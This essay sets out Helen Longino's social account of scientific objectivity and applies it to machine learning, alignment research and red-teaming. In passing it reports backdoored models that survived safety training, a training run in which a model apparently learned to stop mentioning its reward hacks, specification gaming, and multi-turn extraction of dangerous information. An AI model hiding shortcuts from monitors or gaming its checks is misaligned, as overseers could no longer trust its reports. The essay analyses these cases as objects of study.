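# Helen Longino's account of scientific objectivity and its use in AI research

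## How values enter scientific evidence

Helen Longino is an American philosopher of science who addresses the old question of how scientific results can be objective if researchers' values shape them. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she argues that objectivity belongs to research communities rather than individual researchers, and that it depends on whether criticism from different points of view can change what a community believes. Levisohn (2001) quotes her asking what protects knowledge from being "the arbitrary expression of subjective desires".

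The idea that knowledge needs critics is older than Longino's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces it to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1859 that because people are fallible, they can rely on their beliefs only after open discussion. Charles Sanders Peirce thought that a community of inquirers could reach the truth but no single person could, and Karl Popper held that science advances when scientists try to disprove one another's theories. Longino adds an explanation of why even careful and honest researchers need critics, starting from a problem about evidence.

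### From data to hypotheses

Longino calls her position contextual empiricism. It is empiricist because she holds that observations and experimental results are the firmest basis anyone has for judging a theory. It is contextual because data count as evidence only in light of background assumptions, which are beliefs, often unstated, that make the data relevant to a hypothesis. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), Longino explains that researchers need these assumptions because data and hypotheses differ in content. The data may be correlations while the hypothesis is about causes, or the data may be detector signals while the hypothesis is about particles. Logic alone does not lead from one to the other. Philosophers call this gap underdetermination, meaning that data alone do not settle which hypothesis to accept.

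Longino's *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004) gives an example from research on hormones. Suppose researchers find that individuals with more of some hormone also show more of some behaviour. To treat this correlation as evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour, they must assume that hormones are causes or regulators in the processes where they occur. Someone who thought the hormone was a by-product or effect of the process could accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion. Roney (2016), for example, recalls a talk on evidence that testosterone may rise after people win contests for status, and that the rise might then encourage further competition. Testosterone and competitiveness could therefore be correlated because the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or both.

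Stamenkovic (2026) formalises the structure in *The Gap and the Error Arguments for Values in Science*. Let T be a theory, B a set of background assumptions consistent with it, and O an observation. If T and B together entail O, but B alone does not, then O supports the combination of T and B, and by extension T. But a rival theory T′, with other assumptions B′, may entail the same O, in which case O also supports T′. In the hormone case, O is the correlation, T is the claim that the hormone produces the behaviour, and T′ is the claim that the behaviour raises the hormone.

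Inferences in AI research also depend on background assumptions, although Longino's examples come from other sciences and she does not extend her account to AI herself. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A high score is evidence of ability only if the system was not exposed to the answers during training. Red-teaming is deliberately probing an AI system for failures and harmful behaviour. A team that finds nothing has evidence of safety only on the assumption that its members tried the kinds of thing real attackers will try. In alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, good behaviour in a test supports a prediction about behaviour in use only if the system does not act differently under test.

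### Where the values come in

Longino distinguishes two sorts of values in science. Constitutive values, such as accuracy and simplicity, are what people take to define good scientific practice. Contextual values are moral, political, commercial or personal, and come from the setting in which people do science. A researcher may hold a background assumption because it suits a contextual value, and the value then affects the conclusion even without invented data or mistakes in logic.

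One of her cases, which Stamenkovic retells, comes from the study of human evolution. On the "man-the-hunter" account, men's hunting drove the development of tools, cooperation and intelligence, while on the "woman-the-gatherer" account, women's gathering did. The chipped stones that archaeologists have found fit both accounts, and what a researcher takes them to show depends on a prior view about whose work mattered. *Feminism, Underdetermination, and Values in Science* (Intemann 2005) discusses another of Longino's cases, Gregory Pincus's research on the birth control pill. Pincus wanted to limit population growth. According to Carol Korenbrot's critique of his research, this led him to stress possible benefits of the pill, such as protection against breast cancer, and to play down its risks for women. Colleagues who cared as much about women's health as about population would have been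 more likely to notice this.

Longino thinks no mechanical procedure can remove such values from science. Without background assumptions, no data would bear on any hypothesis, so no such procedure can remove the assumptions or the values that some of them carry. It is also not enough for researchers to watch themselves, because people seldom state the assumptions they rely on, and when everyone in a field shares one, nobody there is well placed to question it. Thorough internal review may even entrench a shared assumption, since the assumption keeps surviving review. Someone who does not share it can at least recognize it as an assumption.

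For this reason Longino wants critics with different points of view, from both inside and outside the community. On her account, researchers who learn that they could have assumed something else can keep their assumption unless it conflicts with agreed data or with their own aims, values or other assumptions. But they must admit that it is optional and lower their confidence accordingly.

On Longino's account, objectivity is therefore a property of communities, and it comes in degrees. She distinguishes a narrow sense of justification, in which a claim has survived criticism from every perspective available within a community, from a broad sense that also includes outside perspectives. A claim that has faced more of the relevant critics is more objective, provided the community meets certain conditions for effective criticism.

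Justin Biddle has objected that Longino's account is not really social. He reads her as presupposing individuals who are completely open to any criticism, and such people could in principle criticise their own beliefs alone. Eigi (2015), in *On the social nature of objectivity*, replies that even completely open individuals need a community to provide the criticism that maintains objectivity. Eigi seems right, because people who are willing to hear an objection may not think of it themselves, and they cannot easily examine an assumption they do not know they are making.

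The possibility of testing background assumptions is a harder problem for Longino. Stamenkovic, drawing on the philosophers Stéphanie Ruphy and Ian Hacking, points out that scientists can check these assumptions against experience and often use well-established theories to test new ones. In the hormone example, an experimenter can raise the level of the hormone in some animals, leave it alone in others, and compare their behaviour. This experiment needs its own assumptions, such as those about doses, and Longino holds that the chain of justification eventually reaches assumptions for which no evidence is available. But those remaining assumptions may not favour any political view. Her argument establishes that contextual values can enter through background assumptions, but one has to examine a given piece of research to find out how much they matter there.

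### Simplicity, scope and consistency

Many philosophers accept that there is a gap between data and hypotheses but deny that contextual values are needed to close it. They argue that when two theories fit the data equally well, scientists can prefer the one that is simpler, explains more, or agrees better with accepted theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, the usual reason is that many philosophers take these qualities, unlike political convenience, as signs that a theory is true.

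Longino's 1996 paper is her answer. She begins with a list of theoretical virtues from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science: accuracy, simplicity, internal and external consistency, breadth of scope, and fruitfulness. Beside it she sets a list collected from feminist writing about the sciences. Accuracy is on this list too, under the name of empirical adequacy. The rest are different:

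- novelty, or departure from accepted theories;
- ontological heterogeneity, which a theory has when it treats different kinds of things as equally real and does not rank them as versions of one standard kind;
- mutuality of interaction, which favours explanations in which the factors influence one another over explanations with a single controlling cause;
- applicability to human needs;
- diffusion of power, which favours research that people can use and join without rare expertise or expensive equipment.

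Longino claims that these virtues could help researchers who aim to make power relations between the sexes visible. She does not claim that women naturally think in these terms, and she leaves open whether feminists should adopt the list. She then compares items from the two lists to see whether Kuhn's are as neutral as they look.

Longino's best example is household economics. Standard models treat the head of the household as the economic actor and assume that his spouse, children and elderly parents share his interests. This keeps the theory simple because it has only one kind of actor. A rival theory might treat the household as a group of people with different interests and unequal power. If both theories fit the data equally well, an economist could reject the rival for being less simple only if simplicity were a sign of truth, as it would be if the world itself were simple. The claim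 that the world is simple is metaphysical, and an economist with no grounds for it is in effect choosing by preference. The simple model also lends support to welfare policies that assume each family has one decision-maker, so the choice has practical consequences.

Longino treats external consistency similarly. Some feminist primatologists gave female animals a larger role in their accounts of evolution while keeping the sociobiological framework of their field, which explains social behaviour by natural selection. Longino suggests that this conservatism helped get their work considered. Their critics Donna Haraway and Susan Sperling thought it also left deeper assumptions about competition and self-interest unchallenged.

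The reply challenges the idea that simplicity or consistency is a neutral test for every field and research purpose. It is weaker against the claim that in one particular field the simpler theory is more likely to be true. Longino grants that there may be reasons to rely on the traditional virtues in a given context, as there may be for the alternatives, and that agreement with accepted theories is a good guide to truth where those theories are true. A criterion can also have political effects and still be reliable. Her argument also concerns only one sense of simplicity, the number of kinds of things a theory recognises. Statisticians who prefer a smooth curve through noisy data have a separate reason, because a curve that follows every point tends to predict new data worse.

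The household example also depends on the assumption that both theories fit the data equally well. Stamenkovic thinks such ties are uncommon in practice because scientists usually have too few hypotheses that explain their data.

Intemann raises a different objection to Longino's argument, although she shares the hope that feminist values can have a legitimate place in science. She argues that a gap between data and theory shows that scientists need some assumptions, but not that they ever need value-laden ones. Nor can the gap make a political preference a reason to believe something. Even if scientists have no formula for weighing simplicity against scope, they could still weigh them by the aims of science. Intemann thinks there are two better ways to argue for Longino's conclusion: a theory may have evaluative content, as theories that use the concept of disease perhaps do, or the aims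 of the research may themselves depend on contextual values.

Intemann finds the argument from aims in only one of Longino's works, an article from 1995. But Longino makes a similar argument in the 2004 chapter, where she writes that truth alone cannot direct inquiry because researchers always look for particular kinds of truths, for particular purposes. With this addition, her case is fairly strong for research that has a social purpose, but it remains doubtful that other research requires anything more than accuracy and the other traditional virtues.

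### Relativism, neutrality and politics

On Longino's account, values can motivate scientists to develop an explanation, but the explanation must still fit the data. Her discussion of intelligence testing illustrates this. Suppose that a genetic explanation of racial differences in test scores met every standard of behaviour genetics. In her view, a commitment to equality would not be a direct reason to reject it, but would be a reason to develop another explanation that fits the data equally well. As an alternative, she mentions Claude Steele's theory that anxiety about performance affects the scores.

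Longino gives up part of what many people expect of objectivity, because on her account a theory that one community is justified in accepting at one time need not be acceptable to another community, or to the same one later. She also leaves room for pluralism, the view that a phenomenon may have several correct accounts that cannot be merged into one. *Can Science Be Objective?* (1993), a review essay on her first book, credits her with key insights into the role of values but finds her claim that science is nonetheless objective problematic. Readers who take objectivity to mean describing the world from no standpoint will agree with that criticism. Longino offers a weaker standard, a record of surviving criticism, but people can check that record.

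Longino's view also differs from the value-free ideal, which holds that contextual values should play no part in judging whether the evidence supports a hypothesis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on objectivity explains, nearly everyone accepts that interests influence which problems scientists choose and how others use the results. The dispute is about the role of values in gathering evidence and accepting theories. Longino thinks the ideal fails as advice to individuals, because a scientist who sets aside her personal values does nothing about the values that all her colleagues share. But Longino keeps the ideal's aims, especially impartiality, and argues that a community with several sets of values, all open to criticism, serves those aims better.

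Longino concludes from underdetermination that observation and logic are relevant to what scientists accept but insufficient to settle it. Some sociologists of science went further and concluded that truth and good reasons have no bearing on it. In the 1996 paper, Longino takes up the slogan that "science is politics by other means", which she adapts from Haraway. She thinks people can resist it only if they accept that the justification of scientific standards is local, always negotiated and sometimes political. This does not amount to rule by the strongest, because on her account agreement produced by power or by shutting out dissenters does not count as knowledge. She admits that her conditions for a community are idealistic and will not stop anyone who has force on their side. Critics can still use them to show specifically where an actual community falls short.

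## Values in machine learning and alignment research

In AI research, as in other sciences, the dispute over the value-free ideal is about whether contextual values influence the findings themselves. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung identifies the disputed part of research using a distinction from the philosophers of science Heather Douglas and Kevin Elliott. The external stage includes choosing topics, setting codes of conduct and using results. The internal stage includes designing studies and analysing and interpreting data. Critics of the ideal have to show that contextual values influence the internal stage.

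### Stated values in machine learning papers

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences. They read each paper line by line and recorded how it justified its project, which qualities it presented as merits, whether it considered possible harms, and who employed and funded its authors. *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane's 2022 doctoral thesis, includes an earlier version of the study, describes the method in detail and connects it with Longino's work. The papers date from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The team labelled about 3,500 sentences, and two people separately coded 40% of the papers. Their agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the labels are usable but depend somewhat on who applied them.

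Only 15% of the papers explained how their project met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible negative effects. The published version lists 59 values (the thesis had 67). The most common include performance, quantitative evidence, efficiency and generalisation, which is how well a system handles data it has not seen before. The team also found that these papers had increasingly close ties to technology companies and elite universities.

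Performance and generalisation look like constitutive values, closely related to accuracy. But measuring performance requires a task and a scoring rule, and someone has to decide that the task is worth doing well. That is still mostly a decision about which topics to study. Birhane and colleagues recorded what researchers presented as merits and did not test whether different values would have changed any finding. The newest papers they studied are from 2019, so the percentages describe the field before chatbots came into wide use.

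Later work has widened the search without fully settling this point. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) traces values over time in abstracts from several parts of computer science, but leaves for future research whether they correlate with funding, seniority or citations. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, come closer to the internal stage. They examine one technical decision in medical imaging, whether to use a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks). They find detailed justifications for both using and avoiding such models, and trace these to the researchers' values. Two teams with the same clinical problem may therefore build different systems for partly normative reasons.

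### Algorithms that predict crime

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson makes the stronger claim that even a superhuman engineer with no interest in profit could not build a value-free algorithm that uses real data and affects people's lives. A machine learning program generalises from known cases to new ones, and the known cases always fit more than one generalisation. Programmers have to narrow the choice with parameters, filters and constraints, which Johnson counts among the "canons of inductive inference". These play much the same role in her argument as background assumptions do in Longino's.

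So far this shows only that algorithms need assumptions. Intemann's objection to Longino would apply, since the assumptions might have nothing to do with moral or political values. Johnson therefore adds two arguments from feminist philosophy of science. The first is that nobody can cleanly separate values that point to truth from values that do not. The second concerns inductive risk, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from the evidence. Douglas argues that when one kind of error is worse than another, scientists should consider this when choosing their methods and deciding how much evidence to demand.

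Johnson's main case is the recidivism algorithm, which courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Inductive risk matters here because the probability at which detention is justified depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the estimated probability that a defendant will reoffend, *F* the harm of detaining someone who would not have, and *M* the harm of releasing someone who does. Detention has the lower expected harm when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongful detention is four times as bad as wrongful release, it is 0.8. No one can derive the ratio of these harms from crime statistics. Johnson reads the public disputes about whether these programs are fair as new versions of the old arguments about inductive risk and the distinction between kinds of values.

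One reply is that the program could report *p* and let a judge choose the threshold. Johnson considers a version of this reply in which the value-free ideal applies only to updating probabilities on a fixed body of evidence. She answers that values may still get in, because it is hard to draw the line, and that a program restricted in this way would have very limited use. The second answer seems too strong, since a judge could make good use of an undistorted probability. But someone must also decide which outcome the program should predict. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a system that was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs and used spending on health care as the measure of need. Black patients tended to have less spent on them than other patients who were equally ill, so the system underrated their needs, and would have done so even if it had predicted spending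 perfectly.

### "Aligned" and "harmless" as mixed claims

Dung assumes that values enter many sciences and argues that they enter alignment research more deeply than most. He sets aside the ethical question of which goals an AI system should have and considers only experimental work on technical alignment, where one would most expect science to be value-free.

Dung's first argument uses the concept of a mixed claim from Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher who writes about research on wellbeing. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "This policy raises wellbeing" is a mixed claim because it describes an effect of the policy, and defining wellbeing requires a judgement about what makes a life go well. Dung thinks "this training method makes the model more harmless" is mixed in the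 same way.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In a well-known 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues used this method to make a model helpful and harmless. They did not define either word, but left crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, to judge which answers were helpful and harmless. They acknowledged that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help to settle what a model should do, but considered the crowdworkers' judgements sufficient for exploring technical alignment. When they discuss their results, they no longer mention the assumption that these ratings measure helpfulness and harmlessness.

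Dung shows how much a researcher's view of helpfulness could affect their conclusions about alignment. If long and nuanced answers are often more helpful than users think, because they are rewarding but take effort to read, a model trained on users' ratings would learn to avoid some of the most helpful answers. A researcher who held this view of helpfulness could agree with Bai and colleagues about every rating but would conclude that models are harder to align than they reported.

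They could also agree that training on ratings raises ratings, a finding that contains no moral judgement. The value judgement comes in when someone replaces "rated harmless" with "harmless", which is not a trivial step. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that crowdsourcing and human feedback give neither adequate justification nor political legitimacy to a model's answers on questions where reasonable people disagree. They say the same of constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to a written list of principles.

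Dung's second argument is that errors in alignment research are likely and harmful. The field is young and has no settled methods. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. Calling such a model aligned would be a mistake, and often a worse one than calling a safe model unsafe. Companies use such judgements to decide which systems to release, and governments may use them to decide which to regulate.

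The number of tests a team runs is an example of a choice that depends on how harmful an error would be. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, a team that tries 1,000 independent prompts has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of seeing no failure. With 3,000 prompts, the probability falls to about 5%. Whether 5% is low enough depends on how much harm the dangerous answer could do.

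These two arguments do not cover all AI research. Dung accepts that much machine learning, such as work on accurate image recognition, involves no mixed claims and no great social risk, and that some alignment research on very simple systems is also low in risk. This makes his claim more plausible than the claim that all AI research is political.

He also holds that researchers mostly leave their value assumptions unstated, but his evidence for this is thinner. The experimental alignment studies he discusses appeared between 2022 and early 2024, and none of their abstracts describes an assumption as ethical or normative or presents a conclusion as depending on such an assumption. But he chose these studies as typical examples, and he says that only a comprehensive review could establish how common the practice is.

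### Stating results conditionally

The most serious objection to Dung is that scientists can put the value judgement into an "if" clause. It comes from the work of Gregor Betz, who defends the value-free ideal, and Uwe Peters, who doubts that mixed claims make a science value-laden. Bai and colleagues could have written that *if* crowdworkers' ratings are a good measure of harmlessness, then the training made the model more harmless. Someone who rejects the condition can still accept the whole sentence. The value judgement is then part of choosing a topic, where everybody already allows value judgements. Betz would treat uncertain facts similarly, by having scientists assert only what is beyond reasonable doubt and spell out the remaining uncertainty.

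Dung replies that alignment researchers do not consistently do this, whether or not they could. A paper that describes its use of crowdworkers arguably comes close, since readers can see what "harmless" means in it. But Dung also wants researchers to identify the assumption as an ethical one, repeat the condition where they state their main results, and mention what would follow from other reasonable assumptions. Specialists may not need all this, but officials and customers who read only that a model is harmless will not learn that the word stands for the opinions of a particular group of hired raters.

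However, the reply does not show that alignment research *must* be value-laden, because even on this reply researchers could change their habits. Dung's better point is that they could do so only in part. If value judgements occur at many steps, a fully conditional result has too many "if" clauses for anyone to use, and researchers need further value judgements to decide which alternatives to mention. He therefore recommends conditional statements for a few important and contested assumptions, and openness about the rest where feasible.

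Dung draws on the philosopher Rune Nyrup for his account of openness. Nyrup asks for information that reaches the right audience, that the audience can understand, and that the people giving it can put into words. Each requirement is hard to meet, because researchers make too many choices to report them all, laypeople may not follow the technical terms, and part of what experts know is skill and habit, which is hard to put into words. Nyrup also distinguishes retrospective transparency, about the values that influenced a decision, from prospective transparency, about how the decision may affect things people care about.

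Retrospective transparency works well when the designers knowingly chose a measure. For example, designers of a hiring program who define a good applicant by sales figures can explain why they chose that measure. It works less well when bias is already in the data, since the designers may not know about it, and testing for it requires separate data on what happens to people. It is weakest against specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal terms of its task in a way that nobody wanted. One program for classifying skin lesions learned that photographs of malignant lesions were more likely to include a ruler. No statement of the designers' values would have revealed this. Prospective transparency could in principle have revealed it, but only once someone had noticed the problem.

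### A fall in openly discussed shortcuts

A recent case from Google shows how specification gaming can also mislead the people looking for it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run with a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they do not measure Gemini 4 Argon itself.

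During training, words and phrases about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Taken alone, this drop might suggest that the model had learned to behave better. In Longino's terms, the drop is the data, better behaviour is the hypothesis, and the background assumption is that written reasoning reports what the model does. Under the rival assumption that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, the same data support the hypothesis that it still takes them.

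Google also found that features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common than they were at the start. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Because this is a share of the hacks, not of all the model's answers, it could have risen even if the total number of hacks had fallen.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the beginning, 112 silently and 888 openly. If the 26% rise in suspicious features means 26% more shortcuts, it took 1,260 at the end, about 459 silently and 801 openly. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. The 61% drop measures how often certain language appeared, so it is a poor guide even to the number of shortcuts the model discussed. Such language stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the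 model's reasoning, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

The case supports Longino's account of evidence better than it supports her account of values. The doubtful assumption was factual, and Google could test it by looking at the solutions, much as Stamenkovic says scientists often can. Values enter at other points. Calling a solution a hack means that it is not what the designers wanted, and the acceptable rate of silent hacking depends on what the model will do once people use it. A company with a product to sell might also have accepted the first figure, though Google published the figures that undermine it.

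### Who should examine the assumptions

Dung points out that being open about a bad assumption does not make it better, so he also asks who should examine the values in alignment research. He wants researchers to scrutinise their own and one another's assumptions as rigorously as they treat technical questions, and to invite criticism from ethicists and other outsiders. He also suggests citizens' panels, which are large, demographically representative groups that hear from experts and then deliberate. A panel could consider, for example, whose ratings should decide what counts as harmless. This would reduce the danger that a few researchers impose their values on everyone else by presenting them as technical results.

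Dung does not want the panels to make the final decision, because researchers may know things relevant to the value questions. Many also entered the field because of moral beliefs, such as a concern about human extinction, that Dung thinks they are entitled to act on even if the public does not share them. *Managing Values in Science* (2026) gives another reason for restraint, arguing that a systematic effort to align scientists' value judgements with democratically endorsed values would weaken science. Longino's worry about assumptions that a whole field shares also supports restraint, since it would apply to researchers who had all adopted the majority's values.

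Dung's last proposal is more public funding. A small and fairly uniform group of companies, chiefly Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI with Microsoft, does much of the leading alignment research while also building the most capable systems. Dung worries about "alignment washing", in which a company does safety research for its reputation and neglects whatever would hurt its profits. He compares the possible effect on the field to that of tobacco companies funding researchers who denied that smoking causes cancer. He wants universities, non-profit organisations and researchers from other countries to do more of the work alongside the companies. He does not want the companies to stop, since they would probably spend the money on more capable systems.

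Longino's influence is strongest in this part of the paper. Dung's case that alignment research is value-laden rests mainly on Douglas and Alexandrova, and his remarks on openness draw on Nyrup. He cites Longino's view of objectivity and adds that individual researchers have responsibilities too. His argument for public money requires only that academics, even if they are as biased as companies, are likely to start from different assumptions, so that each group can question what the other takes for granted.

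## What makes criticism effective, and whether red-teaming qualifies

Dung hopes that companies, universities and non-profit organisations will question one another's assumptions, but a field can receive a great deal of criticism without changing. Longino therefore sets four conditions for a community: recognised venues for criticism, uptake of criticism, public standards, and tempered equality of intellectual authority, which forbids using power to shut out relevant perspectives. In a community that meets these conditions, criticism can be transformative, meaning that it can change beliefs, methods or assumptions. A red team's job is to find fault, but interviews with red teamers suggest that red-teaming often falls short of the first three conditions, mainly because other people decide what the team looks for and what happens to its findings.

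### Venues, uptake and public standards

In her 1996 paper, Longino asks for publicly recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. A company would fail this condition if its staff could report a fault in a product but had nowhere to question how the company tests its products.

Uptake means that a community's beliefs and theories must change over time in response to criticism; tolerating dissent is not enough. A conference that invites critics every year and then carries on as before would not meet this requirement. The community doesn't have to accept every objection, because rejecting one and explaining why is also a response.

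The words "in response to" matter, as a recent dispute about neural networks illustrates. Many researchers have held that single neurons in these networks mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons can be understood individually, and in November researchers at Anthropic reported a similar finding. This would be uptake if Cammarata's criticism led the Anthropic researchers to change their minds or methods. If they reached the result independently, their agreement is better evidence about neurons, but not evidence that the field responds to its critics. We can't tell from the dates alone which happened.

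Public standards include the aims of research, background assumptions, rules of method and ethical guidelines. They oblige members to attend to criticism that bears on their aims, but not to all criticism. Even people who do not share all of a community's standards may judge it by them. A community fails this condition if it treats its standards as beyond criticism or keeps them secret, since critics cannot show that it has broken standards they do not know. Longino thinks people can criticise any standard while temporarily holding others fixed. For example, a critic could accept a laboratory's aim of preventing injuries and argue that its test for dangerous advice serves that aim badly.

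### What a community may accept

In the 2004 chapter, Longino uses these conditions to define when a claim is acceptable in a community *C* at a time *t*. There are three requirements:

- data evident to *C* at *t* support the claim, in light of certain reasoning and background assumptions;
- this reasoning and these assumptions have survived criticism from as many perspectives as are available to *C* at *t*;
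- *C* meets the conditions for effective criticism.

Suppose a company's own testers and many invited outsiders try hard to make a certain kind of attack work on its chatbot, and all of them fail. In March the company announces that the chatbot resists such attacks, but in July a student succeeds with one. The company's claim was false all along. It may have been acceptable in March, but it is no longer acceptable once the student has succeeded.

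If only the company's own testers, and no outside critics, had tested the claim, it would have had at most narrow justification. No community can be sure it has achieved broad justification because, as Longino points out, the people who could expose a shared assumption may be too far away in space or time. A company that kept relevant critics out would fail the third requirement, even though her definition may seem to favour a company that lets few critics in, since it mentions only the perspectives that are "available".

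Longino's definition does not make a claim acceptable whenever some group accepts it, although its reference to a particular community invites the objection that she is a relativist in this sense. A group can be wrong about whether its data support a claim and about whether it has listened to its critics. If a company's staff all believe that their model is safe but have never let anyone question their tests, their agreement does not make the belief acceptable.

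Some relativity remains, since Longino allows communities with different aims to accept accounts that cannot be combined. She thinks a conditional judgement might hold for everyone, namely that a given result holds within a framework with a given aim. This is not much help to someone who has to make one decision, such as whether to release a model. Longino discusses a similar case, in which people must estimate how strong or degradable the materials in nuclear waste stores are. She says these estimates cannot be left uncertain, but acting on them too early, without considering the different frameworks that could produce an estimate, might be catastrophic. She wants advisory panels to allow for more than one correct account when they decide, but leaves open how.

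### Who decides which criticism is relevant

If a community's standards determine which criticism is relevant, the community could use them to dismiss anyone who criticises the standards. The philosopher Teemu Lari raised this problem in 2024, with feminist criticism of mainstream economics as the example. Suppose a feminist economist says that the field's aims are too narrow. A mainstream economist could answer that the objection doesn't help the field achieve its existing aims, and so needs no reply. Longino seems to support both of them, since she says that standards are open to criticism and also that a community need only attend to criticism that affects its goals.

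Lari's solution is to separate arguments within a field from arguments about the field. Within a field, its own aims can reasonably limit which criticisms need an answer, but when the argument is about the field itself, critics can appeal to the wider aims of science. This seems a good repair, and it applies directly to red-teaming. A tester who says the company's definition of harm is wrong has not found a harm under that definition, but the company should not treat the report as irrelevant. It needs a place to consider such reports.

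The philosopher Kirstin Borgerson has proposed amending Longino's norms using lessons from medical research. She gives diversity of perspectives a central role and spells out three of the four norms in more detail. She argues that the amended account can deal with "manufactured uncertainty", the doubt that companies create about evidence that their products are dangerous. More detail would help because the uptake condition, as Longino states it, does not specify how long a community may take to respond or how it should treat critics who raise objections only to cause delay.

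### What red teams look for

Two interview studies of red-teaming in practice contain evidence about Longino's conditions, though neither applies them. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it, using the first two interviews to improve their questions and the other 15 for the main study. The participants included employees of technology companies, contractors and university researchers, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, studied people who make or reuse the collections of prompts with which red teams test language models. They invited 76 people and interviewed the 22 who accepted, of whom 15 were PhD students and only three came from industry.

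In several of the companies, managers, clients or officials had set the scope before the red team began. One participant worked on a program that writes comments on a social media platform. His team of four divided up a list of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond those words. Another tested a government chatbot with a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor the internet. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat the terms. These testers could find that a system had broken the standard they were given, but the task included no way for them to object to that standard.

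The researchers whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had more freedom but often inherited their standards too. Ten of the 22 reused existing collections and the categories of harm that came with them, which they rarely challenged. One participant did remove 100 prompts about copyright from a well-known collection because he disagreed with their labels. This changed his own study, but it would count as uptake by the field only if the collection's creators or other users responded to his objection.

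Shared training probably makes such objections less common. All 22 participants had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from other fields. Nineteen studied only exchanges of one prompt and one answer. One of the others had found that a model may refuse an openly dangerous request but give the same information over a longer conversation that hides the purpose. Researchers who test only single prompts cannot discover this.

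In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red-teaming has become narrower in AI than it was in the military, where red teams were meant to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. They want AI red teams to start before a system is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and to include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the relevant field. Such a team would come much closer to Longino's idea of effective criticism than one working from a list of banned words.

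### What happens to the findings

Timing is a serious obstacle to uptake. In Ren and colleagues' study, eleven participants described red-teaming that started only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design is expensive. In one project, testers broke into a weather prediction system and paused the sensors connected to it, and the defenders couldn't fix the weakness. One tester said the leadership was furious, ordered the team to stop its attacks and wanted the defenders to win. Another participant recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

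These cases plainly fail the uptake condition, since the organisations had strong evidence of a problem and put pressure on the people who had found it. In other cases the companies responded, but only as far as regulators required. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety but was content to be the second least.

Outsiders seldom learn enough to object. The university researchers in the study sometimes reported their findings to regulators, while the companies generally avoided doing so. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) add in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that AI companies rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful, and that confidentiality agreements may prevent employees from raising concerns in public. Their essay draws on earlier research about content moderation rather than a new empirical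 study. Outside testers also depend on the company that runs the model. One participant in the 2026 study said that OpenAI had cut off his laboratory's access to its models because a red-teaming project involved harmful content.

Much red-teaming of this kind is closer to quality control than to transformative criticism. However, the evidence is limited because both samples are small, the first comes from one country and the second mostly from universities, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk. Neither group of researchers tracked how many reports led to changes within a company.

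### Twelve reports

Such a count would not be enough. Suppose a company tests a chatbot that answers medical questions, and its red team files 12 reports. Ten describe prompts that make the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose, and engineers patch the model so that it no longer answers those prompts.

The eleventh report is a complaint that the chatbot refuses to discuss high doses with users who say they are nurses. The company rejects it, explaining that it cannot check who is a nurse and that it has publicly committed to putting safety ahead of convenience.

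The twelfth report is about the company's test, which counts a conversation as harmful only if a single answer contains dangerous instructions. The tester shows that a user can collect the same instructions from several answers that are harmless on their own. The company changes its definition to cover whole conversations and rescores its old tests. The number of conversations counted as harmful rises from 8 of 400 (2%) to 30 (7.5%). This changes the company's belief about how safe the model is, although the model itself is the same.

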